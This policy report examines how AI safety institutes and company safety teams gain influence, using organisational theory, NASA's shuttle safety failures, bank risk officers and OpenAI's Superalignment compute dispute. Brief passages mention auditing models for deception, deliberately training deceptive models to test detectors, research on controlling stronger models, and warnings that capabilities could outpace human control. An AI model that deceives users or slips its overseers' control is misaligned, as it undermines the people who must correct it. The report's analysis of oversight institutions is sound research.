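# How AI safety institutes and company safety teams gain and lose influence

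## What are these bodies, and what counts as influence?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models and advise officials on the risks. Company safety teams do related work inside the firms that build those models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both are small units in large organisations. A chief executive, board, minister or president usually takes the final decision, and the specialists have to find a way to influence it with their results.

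A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a long task in steps. Nobody can work out a model's abilities by inspecting its internal numbers, so developers and governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model to break into simulated computer networks and count how many it succeeds in breaking into.

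Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before public release, when a bad result can still change the product. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, described the practice in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see everything a model can do, including things its safeguards would normally block. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never used.

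### Safety teams inside companies

Companies draw the lines between their teams differently and redraw them often, but five kinds of work recur.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend and how to make it do so more reliably. They produce training methods, experiments and papers, and sometimes audit a particular model for tendencies such as deceiving its users. Dangerous-capability testers measure how far a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds when a model reaches a threshold. Much of their work appears in the system card, a technical report that many developers publish alongside a new model.

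Misuse-prevention staff write the rules for users, build classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Security staff protect the environments in which the company tests its models and the models' weights, the files of numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Governance staff draft the safety framework, record who approved what, and deal with regulators and safety institutes. These teams start from quite different positions when they ask the rest of the company for something, because a classifier ships as part of the product and a paper on deception does not.

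In September 2026 several developers publicly committed to keeping teams of this kind by signing a voluntary accord at a White House meeting. The signatories included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that under the accord firms are to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and create board-level committees that receive the audit reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but is not on the outlet's list of signatories. A promise to have a monitoring team does not specify the team's size or whether anyone must act on its findings.

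### The government bodies

Britain set up the first safety institute in 2023, and other governments followed within two years. The institutes' budgets are hard to compare, even those of the two best-documented ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports funding of £66m per financial year. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120m, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not say over how many years.

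CAISI receives $10m a year, about an eighth of the British institute's funding, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The ratio is smaller because Transformer also counts half of a $10m loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15m.

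| Body | Parent organisation | Founded | Latest staff and budget | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | More than 100 technical staff and £66m a year, by the AI Security Institute's own count | None; companies give access by agreement |
| CAISI (United States) | NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce | Announced 2023, opened 2024 | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff and about $15m, by Transformer's count | None; companies give access by agreement |
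| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models under the AI Act; the Commission can fine developers |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | — | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | S$50m for the host centre, from 2022 | None |
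| Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own; a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | C$50m over five years | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | — | None |

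A dash marks a missing figure. The figures for Singapore, Korea and Canada come from founding plans, so they show present size less reliably than the British and American ones.

The Biden administration created the American body as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it at NIST. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a pivot away from "safety". Both can be right, since the center continued testing after "safety" was dropped from its name.

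The third name followed an executive order that President Trump signed in late September 2026. The order requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and to "not acknowledge" the older term, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). For now, the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal statute calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, a phrase from the 2025 renaming.

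This report uses the shorter abbreviation, CAISI, for all three periods. Canada's institute has the same initials. The NIST AI Consortium is a separate group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. It lost the word "Safety" from its name in May 2026.

### What the units compete for

Money, staff and compute (the computing capacity used to train, run and study models) are the most visible things a unit can gain, and they are easy to count. UK AISI lists both its cash budget and priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of public computing facilities among its assets. But a unit can have ample resources and still play little part in important decisions, so it helps to distinguish resources from three other things.

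One form of influence is jurisdiction, the set of matters that an organisation accepts as a unit's business. NIST gives CAISI the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, a limit that separates its work from that of the defence and intelligence agencies. That division could change under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would have developers submit their models to the National Security Agency before release. If Congress passed it, CAISI could keep its full budget while the most consequential reviews went to another agency.

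Codification makes a unit's jurisdiction more secure by writing its existence and duties into statute, which an executive order cannot undo. CAISI had no such statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Decision rights are recognised powers to approve, delay or stop something, rather than just advise on it. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a decision right over model releases. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reported that the order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. The Gottheimer bill would go much further by generally making release depend on the developer carrying out the National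 Security Agency's recommendations.

Access to leaders is another source of influence. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so one person could take a test result to Downing Street. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her move to part-time advisory posts. Access can also threaten a body's independence. When word spread that CAISI's staff were to report informally to a White House office, critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

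### A test for influence

A unit has influence when it uses its resources, jurisdiction, decision rights or access to change a decision, not merely when it has them. A workable test is whether the unit's view differed from what the leaders first wanted and still prevailed.

An invented case shows why the usual measures of influence can mislead. Suppose a developer has two safety teams. The alignment team has 80 people and a tenth of the company's compute, and publishes 30 papers a year. In one year it makes a dozen recommendations, and managers accept them all because they had already planned to do those things. The misuse team has six people and publishes nothing. Four days before a model's release, the misuse team discovers that the model will help a user steal from a hospital's payment system. The head of product wants to launch on time and fix the flaw afterwards. The misuse team asks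 for three weeks to build a filter, and the chief executive agrees to the delay.

The alignment team is far ahead on headcount, budget and publications, and it has a perfect record of accepted advice. By the test, however, it has changed no decisions, while the misuse team has changed one. The proxies still have some value. A team with no staff or compute would never have found the flaw, and the 30 papers may do a great deal of good elsewhere. But the proxies only measure a team's capacity to influence decisions, so we also need evidence that the team used it.

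The test misses influence that works through anticipation. Next time, the head of product may expect an objection and have the filter built early, so no disagreement will ever appear. This could be the most valuable kind of influence. The test can also indicate influence where there was none. The chief executive may have agreed to the three weeks because a large customer had threatened to leave that same morning. So a convincing case needs some evidence of why the leaders changed course.

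Real cases are seldom this complete. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the growing risks. The same day, Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He called for an international agreement in response, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham himself had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This is good evidence that the institute had access to him. Whether it also influenced him depends on what he meant to do before it briefed him, which neither account covers.

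The opposite happened to CAISI in a dispute earlier in 2026. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before the administration imposed export controls on them, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on what followed. The centre did the work in time, but other people seem to have decided the outcome.

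### Limits of the evidence

Applying the test properly requires knowing who wanted what before a decision. Organisations rarely publish that, so some of the evidence comes from leaks. The account of CAISI staff reporting to the White House rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a story from the news site The Information, also based on unnamed officials, about a plan to transfer three senior people there. Together the stories lend some support to the general claim that CAISI staff were moving closer to the White House, but The Information's story describes a formal transfer and the Associated Press's an informal reporting line.

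Former staff are the other main source, particularly for companies. People who resign after losing an argument have a motive to talk about it and more freedom to do so, while those who win tend to stay in their jobs and keep quiet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents defeats.

Companies' own reports have a different bias, because the developer decides what goes in. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the developers chose whom to credit, and CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whose results would be unlikely to appear in a public document.

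Official sources can be incomplete or hard to reconcile with press reports. FedScoop noted that NIST had shared no records of its AI consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet in late November NIST still listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either the halt came a little later than Transformer reported, or it did not cover some reports, possibly those on foreign models.

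The largest gap in the record is disputes that people settle quietly. If a researcher talks an engineer out of a risky training run over lunch, neither writes a memo or has reason to tell a journalist. A lack of recorded victories is therefore only weak evidence that a team has no influence. It is weakest for company teams, because their managers seldom have to answer a legislature's questions about the teams.

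## What does research on organisations say makes a specialist unit powerful?

Much of the record on AI safety units is hidden, so this section draws on research into organisations that could be studied more closely. Two theories deal with departments inside an organisation and two with government agencies. They were written with breweries, universities and the American civil service in mind, not AI. Studies of NASA and American banks are more relevant, because they concern staff whose job is to warn colleagues about danger.

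### Departments that others depend on

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues traced a department's power to the division of labour. Every department relies on others to do its own work, and it gains power when they need it more than it needs them. This happens when the department copes with uncertainty, is central and is hard to replace. Coping with uncertainty means dealing with unpredictable events so that others can plan. A department is central if many colleagues rely on it and the main work would soon stop without it. Such a department controls something that others cannot do without, which Hickson and colleagues called a strategic contingency.

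In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that the idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier had studied state-owned tobacco factories, where fixed rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance mechanics could repair the machines, and they had far more say than their rank suggested. Their power came from being able to end a breakdown, not from the breakdowns themselves.

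Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories. These firms all had the same few departments, so the researchers could compare the same departments across firms. In *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power*, Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974) used interviews and questionnaires to measure the power of 28 departments in seven firms. Coping with uncertainty was most closely related to power, but it was not enough by itself to make a department powerful. The most powerful departments were also central and hard to replace.

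That is a small sample, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule out that departments which already had power claimed the uncertain tasks for themselves. In a later study, *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory, in which the conditions matter more or less depending on how far a department controls what others need. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect how people gain and use power. This gap is serious for safety staff because somebody, usually the chief executive, has to decide which uncertainties are urgent.

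Colleagues can also depend on a department for money. Salancik and Pfeffer (1974), in *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making*, studied the departments of a large American university. The departments that won the most outside grants and contracts had the most power, and powerful departments got more of the university's internal funds. Their advantage was clearest for graduate fellowships, which were scarce and which every department wanted. Grant-winning departments probably gain power because grants pay for overheads as well as research, so the whole university benefits and its leaders try to keep those departments content. An early lead can then grow, because fellowships attract good students, who help to win more grants.

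Scarcity itself seems to increase the role of bargaining in budget decisions. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, examined whether a university set its budgets by routine rules or by bargaining between coalitions, and found that bargaining was most evident when money was relatively short. In an AI company, compute is often the scarcest resource.

In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, Salancik and Pfeffer argued that contests for power help an organisation face its real problems, while formal authority and fixed rules can keep it from facing them. If they are right, a safety team with a strong charter could keep its authority after the danger has moved elsewhere, while a team that understands the new danger might have no charter.

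### Agencies with supporters and a territory

Politicians can cut a government agency's funds or replace its head, yet some agencies get their way against politicians' first wishes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributed this to reputation in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), which compared the American Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. In the successful cases, officials below the top political level first became better than anyone else at something useful. They then won support from groups that had little else in common, such as farmers, women's clubs, newspapers and business associations. Politicians who overruled such an agency risked objections from several directions at once, and no single party or industry could claim the agency as its own.

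For example, Gifford Pinchot ran a small forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture and built relationships with scientists, the press and western land users. In 1905 Congress moved the national forest reserves to his department from the Department of the Interior, which had an older claim to them but a weaker reputation. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous only if it prevails when politicians would have preferred something else, which is close to this report's test of influence.

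His evidence is a detailed comparison of three departments in one country, so it cannot show how large the effect is. Reputation is also hard to measure separately from success, since an agency that wins will tend to look well regarded. But the comparison does rule out political climate as the only reason the Interior Department did worse, since it operated under the same presidents and Congresses as the other two.

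James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about undisputed jurisdiction than about having the largest possible budget, which economists had often assumed was their goal. An agency that shares its territory has to negotiate with rivals and answer to more critics, and its staff find it harder to agree on its purpose. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, long resisted giving the FBI responsibility for drug investigations. The work would have brought more agents and money, but it would also have exposed the bureau to corruption and to quarrels with other agencies.

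Wilson supported this with many cases of the same kind but no systematic test. Most agency heads would take both a bigger budget and a clear territory, so the theory can only be judged by what they do when they have to choose. The theory also describes what agencies prefer and doesn't show that a clear territory gives them influence, since an agency can have a territory to itself because nobody else thinks it is important.

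### NASA's safety staff

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme, which they were responsible for checking. The programme "bought" safety services from offices at NASA's centres, so it decided how much checking to pay for and provided the income of the staff who did it. At the Johnson Space Center, one manager represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, he ran a review in which he had to independently assess his own activities.

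NASA had also heard this criticism after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident listened to many hours of testimony in which no witness mentioned the safety staff, whom nobody had thought to invite to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office but did not give its head direct authority, and the programmes and centres still funded safety work. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that safety offices could not be fully independent while they were funded this way. NASA still had not centralised the funding by 2003.

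The consequences showed during Columbia's last flight. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit to see what damage the foam had done, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The board thought NASA had the burden of proof backwards, and that managers should have required proof that the shuttle was safe.

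The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with control over the shuttle's technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Among the powers that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended were these:

- to write the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
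- to run the systems for recording and analysing hazards
- to decide what counted as an anomalous event
- to verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch

The power to grant waivers was large because NASA's records listed 4,222 critical items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. The power to define an anomaly mattered just as much. When foam came off during a flight in October 2002, managers recorded it as an ordinary "action" item instead of an in-flight anomaly, a category that would have drawn more attention. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins", as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

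The board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The technical authority would control the rules that every engineer worked to, rather than just offer criticism from a separate office, so the programme could not bypass it by ignoring its advice.

The board cited the US Navy's programmes for submarine and reactor safety, and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the Air Force, as evidence that this arrangement works. Launches with Aerospace's involvement had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. That gap probably overstates the benefit, because the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum and the two groups of launches may have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads. The board also chose its examples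 for their good safety records and did not look for independent authorities that had failed. Its diagnosis of NASA is much better supported than its estimate of what independence would achieve.

### Risk managers in American banks

Banks allow a more exact test, because there are many of them and they publish some of the same facts every year. Their risk managers also have to restrain colleagues with strong reasons to go ahead, since traders can earn bonuses from risks that turn out badly only later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a manuscript that the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, measured the standing of these managers at 72 listed bank holding companies. Together the companies held 78 per cent of American banking assets at the end of 2007. The researchers searched company filings for the years 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things:

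- whether the company had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole business
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
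- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the companies

The researchers combined the six measures into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures most of what the measures have in common, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. Companies disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

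Their main measure of losses was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price over its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Across the sample, it averaged 4.7 per cent. In comparisons between companies, a score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year. Within the same company over time, the difference was 13.2 per cent. That would reduce an average bad-day fall of 4.7 per cent to about 4.1 per cent, a useful but modest reduction.

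The pattern also held in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when companies that had a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits. They also seemed to hold fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that relation was no longer statistically significant after fuller adjustment for company size. So it is uncertain whether the risk managers helped by keeping banks out of those securities.

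Banks with strong risk officers may have lower losses because of those officers, or because cautious banks tend both to appoint strong risk officers and to take fewer risks. Comparing each company with itself over time removes any fixed difference in culture, but it cannot rule out that a frightened board strengthened controls and cut risks at the same time. The study therefore predicted each company's later index score from the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size, which a change in the company's own attitude should not affect. The relation held in this test and in another that allowed past losses to influence both later controls and later risk.

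The method assumes that the peers' changes had no other connection with a company's risk. That is plausible but impossible to prove, since companies of similar size often face similar markets and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that both explanations probably applied, and claimed only that changing appetites for risk could not explain the whole result. Their evidence is stronger than a simple correlation but much weaker than an experiment would provide.

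When the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee were measured separately, the committee seemed to account for most of the lower tail risk during the crisis. In the longer data, neither measure had a clear relation to tail risk within the same company. The benefit may therefore depend on having a senior officer and an expert board together. Banks also learned slowly. Those with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker controls in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

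### Do safety staff remove uncertainty or create it?

Hickson's theory is hard to apply to safety staff, because they often create uncertainty. A mechanic ends a breakdown that everyone can see, but a safety tester often reports a fault that nobody had noticed, and may be unable to say how likely it is to do harm. That can leave the head of product unsure whether a planned launch should go ahead. If departments gain power by removing uncertainty, a safety team should be weak, and should become weaker as it gets better at finding faults. Columbia's managers fit this pattern, since they had already decided that the foam was a maintenance matter and a request for photographs threatened to reopen the question.

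The objection is right about leaders who feel no doubt, but many leaders cannot proceed until somebody settles a doubt that they or others have. The Aerospace Corporation's main product is a letter in which it tells the Air Force that a rocket is ready for launch. The official waiting for that letter needs it to settle the doubt. Safety staff can be in the same position as the corporation when a customer, regulator or board insists on an assessment before a release. They are more valuable if nobody else can supply a credible assessment, and if they can explain what repair would change a "no" into a "yes". An accident can have a similar effect by making leaders worry about something they used to dismiss.

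A unit needs more than a required signature to be powerful. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before every shuttle launch, but its staff lacked the independent money and analysis to challenge the programme. They could either accept the programme's conclusions unchecked or argue in committee against people who nearly always had more information. A job title can also bring little power. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis.

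Leaders also have a reason to prefer reviewers who settle doubts quickly and in the leaders' favour. A safety unit therefore needs to be able to withhold approval and survive the dispute that follows. Leaders might want the unit's approval for the reasons Hickson's theory gives, but the NASA evidence explains why some approvals mean very little. Units without this protection have to be useful in other ways, such as by building tools that colleagues want.

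### Predictions for AI safety units

Each prediction below includes a result that would count against it, because these theories would be of little use if they could explain any outcome.

1. Teams whose work has to be finished before a model is released will keep their staff and compute better than teams whose work is advisory. This follows from Hickson's condition of centrality. It would be wrong if companies under pressure protected long-term alignment research and cut the people who build filters for their products.

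2. Units that bring in something scarce, such as outside money, classified knowledge or access to unreleased models, will win more from shared budgets, especially when budgets are tight. A unit that brought in a great deal and still lost out in a shortage would be evidence against Salancik and Pfeffer.

3. A safety institute with supporters in several political parties, in industry and among scientists will survive the loss of its patron better than one that relies on a single minister or president. Carpenter's theory would suffer if broadly supported institutes fell as quickly as the others after a change of leader.

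4. An institute that loses the lead on important tests to another agency will lose influence even if its budget grows, and its leaders will put up more of a fight over territory than over money. The first half extends Wilson's argument from what agencies want to what makes them effective. An institute that shared its territory and still changed more decisions would refute that half, and leaders who gave up territory for a larger budget would refute the other.

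5. A right to approve or delay a release will change decisions mainly where the people responsible for the release do not control the safety unit's money and careers. The NASA and bank evidence both point this way. The prediction fails if teams paid by the product side regularly stop releases, or if independently funded teams with the same right hardly ever change one, even by prompting earlier repairs.

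## How do safety teams in AI companies win and lose staff and computing power?

An AI company divides its compute among three main uses: making new models more capable, studying how to make them safe, and running finished models for customers. Chips are expensive and data centres take time to build, so in any month, giving more compute to one use leaves less for the others.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) analyzes an economic problem in which a regulator wants more safety research and must decide who should give up computing power for it. Taking it from customers worsens their service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability researchers does delay them, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but makes customers wait longer for the benefits. Gan found that taking computing power only from customers does less harm overall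 when finishing the technology would greatly improve their service, and that capability research should contribute as well when the improvement would be small.

In the paper's baseline, moving compute from serving customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for seeing who is likely to object when a safety team asks for more chips, because the team is in effect asking the managers responsible for customers or for capability research to accept fewer.

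OpenAI decided requests for computing power through a budget that it reassessed every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects, called "flex" compute. A research programme that needed a year of experiments therefore had to get its compute approved in four quarterly reviews.

Safety researchers depend on how their company allocates computing power because many of their experiments involve training models. To test whether a method can detect a deceptive model, for example, they may first have to train one to deceive. They also have to repeat the work on larger models, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. If each training run takes two weeks on 500 chips, a team with 500 chips can do six runs in a quarter. A team with 100 chips can do one, or it can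 study a smaller model and hope that the result carries over.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

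Leike wrote on Twitter that the computing power promised to OpenAI's new alignment team was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. For those researchers, the main gain was the promise of computing power.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. Its quarterly budget allocation was far smaller, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source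 said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

### What 20 per cent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The company might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each year, or very little until the fourth year.

If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, it could have kept its promise by giving alignment researchers 2,000 of them for all four years. It could also have given them the computing that 2,000 chips do in one year, spread over four years, which is equivalent to 500 chips throughout. Both arrangements fit the wording of the pledge, but the first provides four times as much compute.

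As the company's computing capacity grows, either promise becomes a smaller share of it. The table is based on the assumption that capacity doubles every year, from S in July 2023 to 8S by the fourth year. The last row is one version of the delayed schedule that Kahn's source described.

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
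| 20% of S every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of S every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of S for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The doubling is probably a cautious assumption. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, but if capacity also tripled each year, alignment research would get 0.7 per cent of the total in the fourth year, even on the most generous reading.

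The word "secured" is also ambiguous. It might cover only the chips OpenAI was already running, or also capacity it had ordered but not yet received, which would make S much larger.

OpenAI also promised the compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' alignment work towards the 20 per cent. Kahn's evidence on what the Superalignment team received is strong, because all his sources agreed. His evidence on whether OpenAI broke its pledge is weaker, because the team existed for only ten of the 48 months and the company could have intended to provide most of the compute later. In any case, the promise was too vague for the researchers to enforce, since it lacked an amount of computing for each quarter and an agreed way of counting it.

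### Why the team ended

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss him, but when the staff rebelled he said he regretted it. Altman returned, and Sutskever never resumed work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this, and sources told him that nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its share.

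One source disagreed, saying the team had faced shortages from the start. If so, losing Sutskever may have made them worse but cannot have caused them. Both accounts reflect poorly on the pledge, because the team should not have needed a powerful patron once it was made.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. In posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time.

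His complaint went beyond his own team's budget. He wanted "much more of our bandwidth" to go to preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society, according to a passage quoted in The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. Sutskever left on friendlier terms. He wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

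OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It did not answer Kahn's questions about compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on rigorously testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

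That preference is defensible, because nobody can test a control method on a superintelligent system that does not exist, but it does not fully explain the dissolution. Superalignment's plan was largely experimental and relied on studying current models, so OpenAI could have moved the team closer to model development without breaking it up.

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the company had abandoned its concern about catastrophic risk. He rejected the alternative explanation that OpenAI had rationally closed an obsolete department whose leaders were trying to stay relevant. Sutskever and Leike, he reasoned, could easily have moved to prestigious work on capabilities, so they had no need to defend a useless team. This is a good reason to think that both men believed in the research. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives, since leaders can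 value safety and still disagree with a particular team, or distrust a man who has just voted to remove the chief executive.

OpenAI also lost safety staff outside its Superalignment team. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". A manager can therefore shrink a team without layoffs by refusing it compute.

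Kokotajlo was a critic who had already resigned, and his count depends on whom he considered an AGI safety researcher. He also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work on other teams, so some of its research continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic later in May to lead a new alignment team.

### Reorganisations from 2023 to 2026

Other companies have also broken up safety teams, and OpenAI has done so repeatedly. The table covers dissolutions, new teams and staff transfers. A dash marks a missing reason.

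| Date | Company | What it did | Its stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Dissolved its ethics and society team during wider job cuts | It had added responsible-AI staff in product teams and a central office |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Created Superalignment | To learn how to control superintelligent AI |
| November 2023 | Meta | Dissolved its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI | To bring them closer to product development |
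| By December 2023 | OpenAI | Replaced its trust and safety division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness | To divide the work among safe deployment, superintelligence and model assessments |
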